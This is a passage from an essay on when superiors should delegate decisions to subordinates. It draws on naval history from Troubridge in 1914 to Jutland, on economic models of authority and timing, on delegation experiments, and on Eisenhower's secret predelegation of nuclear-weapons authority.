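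Despite the acquittal this was wrongful inaction, because Milne would have fought and expected Troubridge to fight.

The prosecutor, Rear-Admiral Fremantle, thought the telegram badly worded. He believed the Admiralty should have given Milne the facts and left the decision whether to fight to the man on the spot. But he also thought Troubridge had overestimated the Goeben. Her boilers were in poor condition, and her own admiral said later that she could sustain only 18 knots. She was also far from any fresh supply of ammunition and might have had to come closer to avoid wasting shells. Troubridge might have lost a ship or two and still slowed her enough for Milne's battle cruisers to finish her off.

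Fremantle's last point shows the problem with using "superior force" as a trigger. Whether a force is superior depends on what the other side is trying to do. If Troubridge's task was to sink the Goeben and keep his squadron intact, she was probably superior to it in open water by day. If his task was to damage her even if he lost two cruisers, she may not have been. His superiors hadn't specified in the order which result they wanted or what losses they would accept, so he couldn't apply the term.

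The term also caused trouble because it looked clear. Milne and Troubridge were each sure what it meant, so neither saw a need to ask. Milne could have discovered on 2 August that they understood it differently by asking what Troubridge would do if he met the Goeben in daylight without the battle cruisers.

### Stating the purpose

Armies were working on this problem before radio. Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the Prussian general staff from 1857 to 1888, used the telegraph heavily but thought no commander was worse off than one with a wire attached to his back. His instructions of 1869 advised senior commanders to order no more than was strictly necessary and not to plan beyond what they could foresee. They were to tell subordinates what to achieve and let them choose the method. Nelson had relied on much the same idea at Trafalgar, but with captains he had briefed himself. The Prussians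 tried to teach it to a whole officer corps, so that a general could rely on subordinates he hardly knew.

German armies kept the practice. In 1982 the US Army made subordinates' initiative a central principle of its main operations manual, a step towards today's mission command.

The US Navy's War Instructions of the 1940s have unusually precise rules for subordinates whose orders no longer fit the situation. The chapter *Command and Operations* defines a mission as a task and its purpose. If something happens that the orders don't cover and there is no time to ask, the subordinate considers whether the task still serves the superior's general plan. If it doesn't, he chooses a new task that does.

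A stricter rule applies when an order does cover the case but is plainly out of date. The subordinate may depart from it if the superior evidently gave it without knowing the situation and rigid obedience would not further the superior's plan. If time permits, he must first report the facts and get new orders. If it doesn't, he selects the task "he believes the senior would assign were he cognizant of all the facts". He must then report the change and the reason for it as soon as possible to the superior and to the other commands it affects.

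Under these rules Troubridge would have had to ask, because he had time. The chapter also requires a superior to state any assumptions that a plan can't work without. If Milne had written that his guidance assumed two battle cruisers would be present, both men would have known when the ships left that the guidance needed review, and Troubridge would have had something to ask about. However, the chapter cautions that subordinates may hesitate to carry out a plan whose stated assumptions turn out to be wrong.

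The word "evidently" is the weak point in the rule about outdated orders. A subordinate can see that an order doesn't fit the situation in front of him, but he can't tell whether his superior is unaware of that situation or knows something he doesn't. An order to sail away from a visible enemy might be based on a decoded message about a larger fleet over the horizon. The rule works best when the superior sends information along with orders, which the chapter also requires.

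A stated purpose alone would not have been enough for Troubridge, because he had two. On 3 August, while Troubridge still had the battle cruisers, Milne told him that the Goeben was his primary objective. Two days later the Admiralty wanted the Adriatic watched to keep the Germans out and to stop the Austrians from leaving unobserved. Troubridge feared that the Goeben was luring him south so that the Austrians could come out behind him. He needed a superior to tell him which purpose came first now that his force was smaller.

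### The case for closer control

Subordinates who act on their own can spoil a larger plan even when they win. In August 1870 a Prussian divisional commander attacked the heights of Spicheren, on the French border, thinking he faced a rearguard when he faced an entire French corps. Other Prussian generals heard the guns and marched to help without waiting for orders, as their training encouraged. They took the heights with heavy losses, but the battle upset Moltke's plan to trap the French with several armies.

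The battle of Jutland, fought in the North Sea on 31 May and 1 June 1916, supports both sides of the argument. About 250 British and German ships fought in mist and smoke. The British commander, Admiral Jellicoe, kept tight control of his battleships, and early on the first evening he moved them from columns into a single line across the Germans' path. Two dozen captains using their own judgement could hardly have done that without collisions.

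After dark, the same habits worked against Jellicoe. The German fleet escaped by crossing behind the British. Several British ships saw it or came under fire, but their captains did not tell him, in some cases because they assumed that the flagship already knew. The Admiralty's codebreakers had read signals that pointed to the German route home, but the Admiralty passed on only part of this. Jellicoe distrusted what he received because London had told him that the German flagship was in harbour only a few hours before he met the German fleet that afternoon.

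Discretion also depends on the quality of the people who hold it. Abel, a US Coast Guard lieutenant who argued for more local autonomy soon after the American invasion of Panama in 1989, wanted only the best people in subordinate commands, but no large organisation can fill every post with such people. A superior who doubts a subordinate's judgement has good reason to keep control, and economists have since modelled this trade-off.

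Superiors also keep control simply because they can. By the 1970s satellite links let officials in Washington speak directly to forces on the other side of the world. Abel tells how Donald Rumsfeld, then Secretary of Defense, steered a navy boat in Beirut by microphone from the Pentagon. A junior officer who knew the harbour shouted from the back of the room that the boat couldn't take that course, because it led into shallow water at low tide. Rumsfeld had a perfect connection to the boat but didn't know the harbour, and it was luck that someone in the room did.

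Close control also changes how subordinates behave. During the 1980 attempt to rescue American hostages from Iran, the commander at the desert landing site had the authority to call off the mission and criteria for doing so. When too few helicopters remained, he still felt obliged to ask for permission. Calling off the mission was the right decision under the plan's criteria, so the case is better evidence that the habit of asking exists than that it does harm. But the same habit could be disastrous when there is less time to act.

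Some commanders limited their superiors' interference by sending them large amounts of information. During the American invasion of Grenada in 1983, Vice Admiral Joseph Metcalf sent so many situation reports that reading them left his superiors less time to tell him what to do.

Abel would reserve a short list of decisions for top leaders, including the use of weapons of mass destruction and the first use of force against a country at peace with the United States. Commodore Jones's decision to land at Monterey would have been one of them. In 1843 President Tyler could plausibly say that Jones had acted on his own. Abel argues that instant communication has weakened that excuse, because other governments now tend to assume that the president ordered even minor actions.

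Abel cites Libya, Grenada, the Falklands and Panama as evidence that restraint at the top works. In three of the four, the United States was fighting a far weaker opponent and might have won under almost any system of command, so those three are a poor test.

### When the link fails

Abel also expected a capable enemy to attack communications, and thought that a force used to detailed orders would then stop functioning. American planners now expect such failures. *Military must train to fight when communications break down* (Losey, 2023) quotes Andrew Metrick of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, who takes it "as a given" that communications will fail in places.

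In Ukraine, radio links fail every day. *Of fiber-optics and FPVs* (Gosselin-Malo, 2025) draws on an interview with a Ukrainian drone trainer to describe a back-and-forth contest over frequencies, in which operators exploit momentary vulnerabilities. Some drones now trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming can't affect. This is strong evidence that an enemy can break a link at close range, but only indirect evidence about command, because these links connect pilots to aircraft, and a commander may still reach a pilot by other means.

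Jamming also rarely blocks every message. In 1914 the Gloucester got her reports through by changing wavelength, though some arrived late. A subordinate on a partly jammed link can't tell whether silence means that the superior agrees, hasn't decided or never received the question. After Troubridge turned away, he seems to have hoped that Milne would order him back to the chase, but he heard nothing. Milne had read the signal more than an hour after Troubridge dictated it, and thought it was already too late to do so. An order can remove this doubt by stating what the subordinate should do if no answer comes within a set time. Troubridge's orders had no such provision, and he took his ships to Zante.

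## When is it better to let a subordinate act than to wait?

Fremantle thought the Admiralty should have left the decision to the man on the spot. Jellicoe, however, could hardly have formed his line of battle if every captain had chosen his own course. Economists have studied the same choice, mostly for companies, where a manager can decide something herself or leave it to an employee who knows more about it. Their models leave out most of what matters in a war, but they show which facts the answer depends on.

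### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A board of directors has the right to reject the chief executive's plans, but a board that knows too little to judge a plan will usually approve it, and then the chief executive has real authority.

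In their model, a superior and a subordinate choose one project from several that look alike until somebody investigates. The superior's favourite project is worth B to her. The subordinate's favourite, which may be a different project, is worth on average a fraction *a* of B to her. If *a* is close to 1, the two nearly always want the same thing. When the superior keeps the right to decide and her own investigation succeeds, she picks her favourite. When it fails, she does best to approve the subordinate's proposal unexamined, because a project picked blindly could be a disaster.

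A subordinate who thinks his superior is likely to overrule him investigates less, because much of his work would be for nothing. Once he has the right to decide, nobody can overrule him, so he works harder. The superior gains from the subordinate's initiative but loses control over the choice.

In an invented example, the superior's favourite project is worth 100 to her and the subordinate's is worth 80. If she keeps the right to decide, she finds her favourite half the time, and the discouraged subordinate finds his 30% of the time. She gets 100 in half the cases and 80 in 30% of the rest, an average of 62. If she hands over the decision, he finds his favourite 80% of the time, and she finds hers and suggests it in a fifth of the remaining cases, which raises her average to 68. But if his favourite were worth only 50 to her, and both worked as hard as before, she would average 57.5 by keeping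 the decision and 44 by handing it over.

Aghion and Tirole conclude that superiors should hand over decisions that matter little to them but a lot to the subordinate, that they trust the subordinate to make, and that they have no special knowledge about. Starting a war would be among the last decisions to hand over, which fits Abel's short list. The argument about initiative applies only to people. A ship's gun tracks missiles just as well when the crew might overrule it, so a navy that delegates to a gun gains speed but no extra effort.

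Real authority can shift without any change in the rules. A superior with many subordinates has less time to check each of them, so she approves more of what they propose. Vice Admiral Metcalf exploited this off Grenada by sending his superiors more situation reports than they could keep up with. Keeping the right to decide can also leave a superior less informed. In the model, a subordinate whose interests differ sharply from hers will withhold information that would help her investigate, because she might use it to overrule him.

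Under an intermediate arrangement, the subordinate acts without asking, but the superior can stop him afterwards. Intervening has drawbacks, so she does it only when the stakes outweigh them. An advance authorisation with a right of recall works this way, as long as somebody can still undo the action.

### How long should a superior check?

Aghion and Tirole treat urgency as a separate case, in which the superior starts checking only after the subordinate has made a proposal. Their example is a product that a better one will soon replace, but the same reasoning applies to an emergency.

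Suppose an intruder is copying a company's files and will have all of them in T minutes. A technician proposes to disconnect a particular server. If it is the right one, the copying stops; otherwise, nothing happens. The manager can approve at once or check the logs first. The technician is right with probability *a*. Each minute of checking gives the manager a constant chance, *h*, of finding the right server herself.

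If she checks for one more minute, she gives up the files that approval would have saved in that minute. Measured in minutes of copying prevented, that is *a* on average. In return she has a chance *h* of finding the answer, which would raise her average gain from *a* to 1 for every minute that remains. She should stop checking at the time S when the cost and the benefit are equal:

a = h × (1 − a) × (T − S), which gives S = T − a / ((1 − a) × h)

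This is Aghion and Tirole's result for the simplest case, in which *h* is constant and later benefits are not discounted. If the technician is right 80% of the time and checking takes ten minutes on average, then *a* is 0.8, *h* is 0.1 and the last term is 40 minutes. The manager should therefore approve without checking if the window is 40 minutes or less.

| Window | Longest time spent checking | Chance of finding the answer in that time |
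|---|---|---|
| 40 minutes or less | none | 0% |
| 45 minutes | 5 minutes | 39% |
| 50 minutes | 10 minutes | 63% |
| 60 minutes | 20 minutes | 86% |

A manager with 40 minutes should skip a ten-minute check, because the technician is usually right and the intruder goes on copying during the check. Even with a 60-minute window, the best amount of checking prevents only slightly more copying on average than immediate approval does, about 50 minutes compared with 48. If the technician were right only half the time, the 40-minute limit would fall to ten. A person who approves a machine's advice within seconds may be making a sound judgement of this kind, or may not be thinking.

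A subordinate could take advantage of this by holding back a proposal until there is no time to check it. Aghion and Tirole mention the possibility but point out that only a subordinate whose aims differ from his superior's would benefit. A late proposal might therefore make the superior suspicious and lead her to check it more thoroughly.

The 40-minute figure also depends on the benefit shrinking steadily over time. The fort that a governor offers to a commodore is worth the same on the first day as on the thirteenth, provided the commodore takes it before the rival fleet arrives. He loses nothing by waiting until the last moment, so he should use all the time before then to check.

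Often nobody knows when the window will close. Aghion and Tirole don't cover this case, but the arithmetic is similar. Suppose the action is worth the same whenever it happens, and the window is equally likely to close in any minute. Checking beats immediate approval only if the window lasts, on average, longer than a / ((1 − a) × h), which is again 40 minutes with the numbers above. A subordinate who thinks a rival may arrive at any moment will therefore skip even a fairly quick check, needlessly if he is wrong about the rival.

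### When a wrong approval does damage

In the example so far, disconnecting the wrong server did no harm. An extension of the model, which is not in Aghion and Tirole's paper, can add a cost. Let a right approval gain B for each minute that remains and a wrong one lose L, because the company's shop goes offline, say. An unchecked approval is then worth *a* × B − (1 − *a*) × L on average. Dividing by B gives

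v = a − (1 − a) × L/B

and *v* takes the place of *a* in the formula for S. The table keeps the technician's 80% and the ten-minute check.

| L/B | v | Longest window in which to approve unchecked | Longest check in a 60-minute window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 40 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 1 | 0.6 | 15 minutes | 45 minutes |
| 2 | 0.4 | about 7 minutes | about 53 minutes |
| 3 | 0.2 | 2.5 minutes | 57.5 minutes |
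| 4 or more | 0 or less | none | 60 minutes |

Once L/B reaches *a* / (1 − *a*), which is 4 here, unchecked approval is never worthwhile. The manager should check until the window closes and, if she still doesn't know, do nothing.

The same limit applies to a superior who writes an advance authorisation, because she approves every future case without checking any of them. If there will be no time to consult, she only has to ask whether *v* is positive. It is positive when the fraction of cases the subordinate gets right exceeds L / (L + B), where L is the harm from wrongful action and B is the harm from wrongful inaction. B is very large when a missile will sink the ship, so a gun that is often wrong may still be worth switching on. If a wrong action could start a war and do a hundred times as much harm as a right one does good, the subordinate would have to be right more than 99% of the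 time.

This limit also holds when the gain and the loss each happen all at once, but the table's figures in minutes do not. In a mixed case, a shorter window can even be a reason not to act. Suppose disconnecting the wrong server immediately does as much damage as 20 minutes of copying, while the gain from disconnecting the right one still builds up minute by minute. With less than five minutes left, an unchecked approval would do more harm than good on average, because the damage would be just as large and there would be few files left to save.

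The hardest number to estimate in all these calculations is *a*. Upshur and Bancroft had no record of how often commodores judged correctly whether a war had begun, since each commodore faced the question about once. Operators of a gun or a computer program can run thousands of tests, but the tests may not resemble the emergency.

### Eager and slow subordinates

In the cases so far, the superior could choose only whether to approve. In many others, the superior and subordinate agree on the action but disagree about when to take it. In *Timing Decisions in Organizations*, Grenadier, Malenko and Malenko (2016) found that the value of delegating then depends on whether the subordinate is too eager, like Commodore Jones, or too slow, like Commodore Sloat.

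One of their examples is an oil company that must decide when to drill a well. Everybody can see the oil price, X. Only the regional manager knows how much oil the well holds, θ. Drilling costs I, so the company gains θX − I. The manager gains the same plus a private benefit *b*, which is positive if he is eager to drill and negative if he would rather put it off. Each of them would like to drill when the price first reaches a threshold:

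superior: X = k × I / θ

subordinate: X = k × (I − b) / θ

The factor *k* is greater than 1 because waiting is worthwhile when the price might rise further. Its size depends on how fast the price grows, how much it fluctuates and how heavily the company discounts the future. With the values in an illustration by Grenadier and colleagues, *k* is about 1.92. If drilling costs 1 and θ is 0.5, the superior wants to drill at a price of 3.84. An eager manager with a *b* of 0.25 would drill at 2.88, and a slow one with a *b* of −0.25 would wait for 4.79.

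Suppose the superior keeps the decision and asks the manager to tell her when to drill. When the slow manager says "now", she realises the best moment has passed. She can't go back, so her best choice is to drill at once. He knows she will follow his advice, so he has no reason to mislead her. She gets his information a little late, but keeps her authority.

When an eager manager says "now", however, she can work out that he wants to drill too early, and wait. He foresees this and exaggerates how much oil there is, which makes his advice less useful to her. If his bias is small, she would do better to let him decide, even though he will drill a little early.

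Grenadier and colleagues also give a simpler example without prices. If the example is put in hours, the best moment to act is equally likely to fall at any time between one and two o'clock. The subordinate knows the moment but would like to act seven and a half minutes later, or earlier, than the superior. The table gives the typical gap between the time of the action and the superior's ideal time, calculated from their example as the square root of the average squared error.

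| Arrangement | Slow subordinate | Eager subordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Superior acts at half past one without advice | 17.3 minutes | 17.3 minutes |
| Superior decides after one message sent in advance | 11.5 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| Superior decides and stays in contact | 6.8 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| Subordinate decides | 7.5 minutes | 7.5 minutes |
| Subordinate decides within a time limit | 6.8 minutes | 6.8 minutes |

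The figure for staying in contact with an eager subordinate assumes that, as in the main model, continuous contact with him is no better than a single message. With a slow subordinate, the superior acts when he tells her to, or at seven and a half minutes to two if she has heard nothing by then. Because of that deadline, she does slightly better than if she had delegated the decision outright. For the eager subordinate, the best time limit is a ban on acting before seven and a half minutes past one.

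The advice to keep control over a slow subordinate therefore holds only if the link works until the moment of action. If he can send only one message before the link fails, the typical error rises from 6.8 minutes to 11.5, and it becomes better to let him decide. The error rises because he no longer tells his superior the truth. If he told her the best moment in advance, she could act exactly then, which is earlier than he wants. With an eager subordinate, losing the link doesn't change the choice, because delegation was already better.

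Another assumption of the model is that the superior can act herself as soon as she hears from the subordinate. Bancroft, in Washington, couldn't take San Francisco himself. His alternative to relying on a slow commodore's judgement was to send an order that would arrive months late, so the result is no argument against giving Sloat authority in advance. The result applies much better to a headquarters with a good radio link.

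Grenadier and colleagues also find that a slow subordinate speaks up sooner if his superior might learn the facts independently, because he then gains less by stalling. If the superior is the one who is too eager, she can get perfectly timed decisions by relying on an unbiased subordinate, because her own preferred moment has already passed by the time he recommends acting.

### Limiting what a subordinate may do

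Many decisions concern how much to do and allow only one chance to consult. For these, Dessein's *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002) shows that a superior should delegate rather than ask for advice unless the conflict of interest is large compared with her own uncertainty. A subordinate who decides for himself is wrong by exactly his bias, but the same bias distorts his advice by much more. In the clock example, if he wanted to act one minute early, delegation would result in his acting one minute early, whereas relying on a single message in advance would leave a typical error of about four and a half minutes.

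A superior can also delegate but rule out some actions. The economist Bengt Holmström began the study of such limits in the 1970s. Arve and Honryo (2015) work through a standard case in *Delegation and Communication*. The right level of force is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and the subordinate always wants to use 10 points more than his superior would. The superior's best limit is 90. The subordinate then uses 90 whenever the right level is above 80. In those cases the right level averages 90, so the limit is neither too high nor too low on average.

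Below the limit he still uses 10 points too many, so the rule prevents only the largest excesses. The rule reduces the superior's average loss, measured by the squared error, by about 13%. If he wanted 25 points more than she did, the best limit would be 75, and it would reduce her loss by a third. If he wanted 50 points more, the best limit would be 50 and he would always use all of it, so she might as well fix the response in advance.

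Arve and Honryo then let the subordinate consult the superior instead of acting within the limits. The more likely the superior is to be available, the fewer actions she should permit. A sensible order might therefore give narrow powers while the link works and wider ones when it fails. The Federal Highway Administration's order does roughly this, since field officials receive the administrator's powers only when they can't reach anyone higher. Arve and Honryo also find that a superior with two identical subordinates does best to be always available to one and leave the other entirely free. If she divided her attention equally, she couldn't reliably advise the first or promise the second real freedom.

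Dessein's less intuitive result is that a right to reject the subordinate's choice usually makes the superior worse off, unless their interests are extremely far apart. This is presumably because a subordinate who expects a veto chooses proposals that will get past her, and she learns less about the situation from them. The result concerns subordinates who know more than their superiors and have different aims. It applies less to a machine that misreads its sensors, because the machine isn't choosing its proposals to avoid a veto.

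### Why do superiors keep decisions they should give away?

The models assume that superiors care only about results. Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2013), in *The Lure of Authority*, tested this with a game based on Aghion and Tirole's model. The 504 participants, mostly students in Zurich, played for money.

Each superior and one subordinate faced 36 cards. One card lay face up and paid both players 10 points. Among the 35 face-down cards, one was the superior's favourite, one was the subordinate's, and the rest paid nothing. A favourite card paid its owner 40 points and the other player either 20 or 35. The superior first decided whether to keep the right to choose a card or give it to the subordinate. Both then paid for a chance, from 0 to 100%, of seeing all the cards. The player without the right to choose could recommend a card to the other player, who then chose. Most participants played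 ten rounds, with changing partners.

| Superior's points from the subordinate's favourite card | Subordinate's points from the superior's favourite card | Delegation predicted | Delegation observed | Superior's average points if she kept the decision | Superior's average points if she delegated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 35 | 0% | 16.3% | 18.3 | 17.6 |
| 20 | 20 | 0% | 13.9% | 19.0 | 15.0 |
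| 35 | 35 | 100% | 35.5% | 19.1 | 24.9 |
| 35 | 20 | 100% | 42.7% | 18.4 | 26.6 |

Superiors delegated more often when it was more profitable, as the model predicts, but far less often than they should have. In the last version of the game, those who delegated earned about 45% more than those who didn't, and their subordinates earned more too. Yet 40% of the superiors never delegated.

The superiors who delegated may have been better players, so the difference in earnings could exaggerate the cost of keeping control. But Fehr and colleagues also asked the superiors how hard they expected their subordinates to work. By the superiors' own estimates, 92% of the decisions to keep control in the last version lost money compared with delegating, and 75% would have even if the superior had made no effort after delegating. Inexperience doesn't explain much of this either. In a version with 50 rounds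 and a larger reward for delegating, superiors delegated in only 56.5% of the last 25 rounds.

Part of the reason seems to be that superiors dislike being overruled. A superior who had delegated got the same points from the subordinate's favourite card whether or not she had seen the cards herself. But if she had seen them and he chose a card that was worse for her, she was less likely to delegate in the next round. Fehr and colleagues think people avoid choices they might regret.

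The subordinates' behaviour made keeping control more damaging than the model predicts. Depending on the version of the experiment, between 30 and 50% of players without the right to choose made no effort, though a small effort required little of them and was nearly always worthwhile. The loss of initiative that Aghion and Tirole described therefore occurs, at least in a laboratory, and is larger than they assumed.

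Other experiments also show that people will pay for control. *Organizations with Power-Hungry Agents* (Dessein and Holden, 2021) cites one in which participants gave up 8 to 15% of their expected earnings to control their own payoff. In another, the right to decide was worth an extra 17% of the money at stake, and proportionally more when the stakes were higher. This last finding suggests that people would still be reluctant to give up control when they had more at stake than a student risking a few francs, though no laboratory can reproduce the stakes an admiral faces.

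*On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights*, by Ferreira and colleagues, used experiments in France and Japan to compare three possible motives for valuing the right to decide. Only a wish to rely on oneself had a significant effect, so the motive need not be a love of power. A superior who wishes to be self-reliant might resist delegating to a machine as much as to a person.

Some superiors also have a good reason to keep the decision, because people give more honest advice than the models assume. In *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026) let managers choose between asking an informed worker for advice and delegating to him, with or without limits. There were three projects and four possible situations. The manager and worker preferred the same project in three situations and wanted opposite things in the fourth. In theory,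 a manager who delegates should give the worker full freedom if the chance of agreement is above 70%, ban the project most likely to hurt her if it is between about 52% and 70%, and give him no choice below that.

Managers who delegated imposed tighter limits when conflict was more likely. But the likelihood of conflict had no clear effect on whether they delegated, and many preferred to ask for advice. The workers almost always told the truth when both sides wanted the same thing and misled the manager mainly when they didn't. Advice was therefore more useful than the simplest version of the theory predicts, so a superior who has time to ask loses less by asking than Dessein's model implies. This doesn't excuse the superiors in the Zurich game, who expected their subordinates to work hard and still wouldn't let them choose.

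Dessein and Holden argue that reluctance to delegate does the most harm at the top of a hierarchy. In their example, a university president knows little about a particular appointment in economics. She could leave it to the dean of the business school, whose interests are fairly close to hers. But the dean may know just as little and pass the decision on to the head of the economics division, who cares mainly about that division. The dean risks less by delegating, because the head of the division knows the candidates and will decide personally. The president therefore has more reason than the dean to hold on to the decision, even if they enjoy power equally. Dessein and Holden derive this from a model and don't test it, but it would apply to any head of government whose generals might pass a decision further down.

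## Who may use nuclear weapons if the president cannot be reached?

Dwight Eisenhower, US president from 1953 to 1961, secretly gave several senior commanders authority to use nuclear weapons if they couldn't reach him. He worried that they would pass it further down. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington that gets secret documents declassified, he didn't want lower-level commanders, such as the head of the Seventh Army in Europe, to have this authority without his specific approval.

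### Always and never

A nuclear weapon must always be usable when the president orders it, even after a surprise attack, and must never go off otherwise. Peter Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University, named this the always/never dilemma. In *Use of Nuclear Weapons Authority* (2017), he explained to a Senate committee why both demands matter. If an enemy thought a clever first strike could stop the United States from firing back, it would have a strong reason to strike early in a crisis. But a single unintended explosion could start a war that threatens civilisation.

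Many safeguards against unauthorized use of nuclear weapons also make it harder to retaliate. A permissive action link is a lock that leaves a weapon inert until somebody enters a code. It stops a thief or a rogue officer, but it would also stop a loyal crew whose superiors died before they could send the code. With predelegation, an enemy can no longer prevent retaliation by killing the president, but more people can start a nuclear war, including, as Feaver put it, "someone confused in the fog of battle".

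The two failures roughly match wrongful inaction and wrongful action, though "never" also covers accidents in which nobody decides anything. Feaver and Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, add a third demand, that civilians control nuclear weapons far more tightly than other weapons. A general who followed his predelegated instructions perfectly would meet the first two demands but not the third, because he would be running a nuclear war instead of an elected leader doing so.

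### Shooting down bombers

Eisenhower began with air defence. In February 1955 a panel of scientists and engineers led by James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, advised him on the danger of a surprise attack. The National Security Archive's *Deployments Had Dangerous Potential Because of Predelegation Arrangements* (2010) explains that anti-aircraft weapons of the time often missed high, fast bombers, but a nuclear blast could destroy them without a direct hit. Once radar had found the bombers, there would hardly be time to ask the president, so the panel recommended "advance authority for the instant use of atomic warheads".

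It also thought a mistake would do little harm, because the warheads were small and would explode high up. Even if the military fired all of them, together they would be about as powerful as one strategic weapon. If that was right, the case for advance authorisation was strong, since a bomber that got through could destroy a city.

Eisenhower approved the authorisation on 18 April 1956 and meant it to be secret. But in September 1957 General Earle Partridge, who commanded the air defences and held this advance authority, told a magazine that he could use any weapon against a hostile aircraft "without reference to anybody". When a newspaper repeated this a year later, the Pentagon asked for an explanation. It had recently sent out a message withdrawing permission to discuss the subject, but Partridge had misread it. The wording left him unsure whether it applied to him, so he ignored it.

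By 1961 air-defence weapons made up as much as a fifth of the American nuclear arsenal. During the Cuban missile crisis the next year, senior defence officials wanted to meet any bomber attack with conventional weapons only. They didn't realise how heavily air-defence plans relied on nuclear ones.

### Eisenhower's objections to the drafts

On 22 May 1957 Eisenhower approved a much broader authorisation. A week earlier, Smith and Bowie (1957), in *Use of Nuclear Weapons*, had advised the Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, to accept predelegation to the head of Strategic Air Command, which ran the long-range bombers and missiles. Lay, in *Memorandum From Lay to Gray*, a White House analysis of September 1958, lists what the authorisation covered:

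- defence of the United States and its territories against attack by air or sea
- defence of American forces abroad and in international waters against Soviet or Chinese forces
- retaliation after a nuclear attack on the continental United States

Eisenhower's advance authorization for commanders to use nuclear weapons was not to take effect until the Defense Department had written detailed instructions, the State Department had agreed to them and Eisenhower had approved them. That took until 1959. Dulles feared that the instructions would leak to allied governments, which might then restrict American weapons on their soil or expel American forces. According to *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001), Eisenhower's response was that only six or seven top commanders would read the instructions, and each would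 have to certify that he had shown them to nobody.

Eisenhower was more worried about loose wording. The *Memorandum for Record of Meeting Between Eisenhower and Gray*, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, records that he reviewed a draft with Gordon Gray, his national security adviser, on 10 September 1958. The draft gave "a submarine attempts submerged penetration of a major port" as an example of an attack. Eisenhower emphatically rejected this example. He said the navy had other ways to deal with a submarine and compared the intrusion to American planes flying over the Caspian Sea.

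He also refused to let an attack on American forces abroad justify a nuclear strike on the Soviet Union if the attack neither involved nor threatened the continental United States. He wanted the section on retaliation to include a way for commanders to confirm that a nuclear attack had really happened. He recalled Orson Welles's 1938 radio play, in which fake news bulletins had convinced some listeners that Martians were invading. He had the word "clearly" added to the general condition, so that commanders could act only when there was clearly no time for the president to decide.

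The draft also let commanders assume that an unidentified submarine or aircraft taking part in an attack was Soviet or Chinese. Lay asked whether it might instead belong to a country in the Middle East.

In December, Eisenhower asked whether the revised instructions applied only if the enemy used nuclear weapons. According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conference with the President*, Gray answered that they applied to any attack, nuclear or not, that threatened to destroy American forces overseas. Eisenhower then asked whether a commander would decide, if an enemy submarine put two torpedoes into an aircraft carrier, that he had to destroy targets on land to protect his other ships. He also mentioned the 1937 sinking of the *Panay*, an American gunboat, by Japanese aircraft in China as the kind of incident he didn't want to grow into a major attack.

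Donald Quarles, the deputy secretary of defense, replied that the paper set out only principles and that each commander's instructions would cover such cases. Censors have redacted most of the limits on action in the published versions of those instructions, so outsiders can't tell whether anybody ever answered the question about the carrier.

In November 1959 Eisenhower, who didn't want to rely on the wording alone, asked Thomas Gates, Quarles's successor, to brief the commanders so that they would all be "of one mind as to the letter and the spirit" of the instructions. Milne and Troubridge had needed a similar conversation about "superior force" in 1914.

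### What the instructions allowed

The table below draws on Burr, a National Security Archive (2001) summary, and censored copies of the texts sent to two commanders (Office of the Historian, *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* and *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*). The duty to report comes from a February 1957 draft that Wellerstein (2020) summarises in *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons*.

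| Part of the order | Provision |
|---|---|
| Who could act | Named commanders, including the heads of Strategic Air Command and of US forces in Europe and the Atlantic. The Secretary of Defense could also order retaliation |
| Trigger | A major attack on US territory or on major US forces, when circumstances clearly left no chance of getting a decision from the president or a stand-in |
| Evidence | For retaliation, confirmation of a nuclear attack by procedures that the president had approved |
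| Permitted actions | Defence against the attacking forces. Retaliation only after a nuclear attack on the United States, and only against "the enemy identified as responsible" |
| Expiry | As soon as communication with the president or a stand-in became possible |
| Recall | Commanders had to warn bomber crews that they might be called back before they reached their targets |
| Report | Immediately, to the president |

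The definition of an attack excluded small incidents by requiring that Soviet or Chinese forces attack a major American force "with the evident intention of rendering them militarily ineffective". The commander had to judge that intention himself, probably within minutes.

Each commander also had to make sure that the authority was "not assumed through accident or misinformation". To prevent this, the Atlantic commander's text required him to identify all possible means of communication in advance and be ready to use them. He could "assume that an attack has occurred on the United States" only when he had established that communication was impossible.

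Under this rule, silence counted as evidence of an attack. The failure of many independent channels was strong evidence, but channels that seemed separate might depend on the same cable or relay station. In November 1961 a fault at a single relay station in Colorado cut Strategic Air Command off from its warning radars. Eisenhower had wanted commanders to know for a fact that an attack had occurred. The Atlantic commander's rule seems weaker, but censors have removed the sentences around it, which may have required more.

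Another loophole concerned how hard a commander had to try to reach the president. According to a 1964 summary quoted by the National Security Archive, a commander had to "make every effort" to consult the president that was "consistent with the preservation of his command". A commander who expected enemy missiles within minutes could have read this as permission to stop trying.

The largest gap concerned conventional attacks. As Burr points out, if the Soviet Union and its allies had overrun American troops in West Germany without using nuclear weapons, the American commander in Europe could have started a nuclear war. Eisenhower had reservations about this and had asked Gray about it directly. But the instructions were consistent with his strategy for Europe, which depended on using nuclear weapons early, and he thought Soviet leaders would not risk their own destruction by attacking. The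 danger was that a general under fire would have to decide whether an attack was large enough to justify using nuclear weapons.

Eisenhower was confident that his commanders would keep to the rules, but some of them gave reason for doubt. Feaver and Geers quote General Curtis LeMay, the head of Strategic Air Command, who told a presidential commission in 1957 that if he saw the Russians massing planes for an attack, he would destroy them before they took off. The instructions required that an attack had already happened. LeMay may have been boasting, and he had left the command by the time the instructions reached it, but he is a good example of an eager subordinate.

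### What Kennedy and Johnson changed

Ten days after John F. Kennedy took office in January 1961, his adviser McGeorge Bundy warned him that, under the instructions, a commander who faced a large Russian military action and couldn't reach the president might "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative". According to the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998), Kennedy kept the instructions in force, including during the Berlin and Cuban crises.

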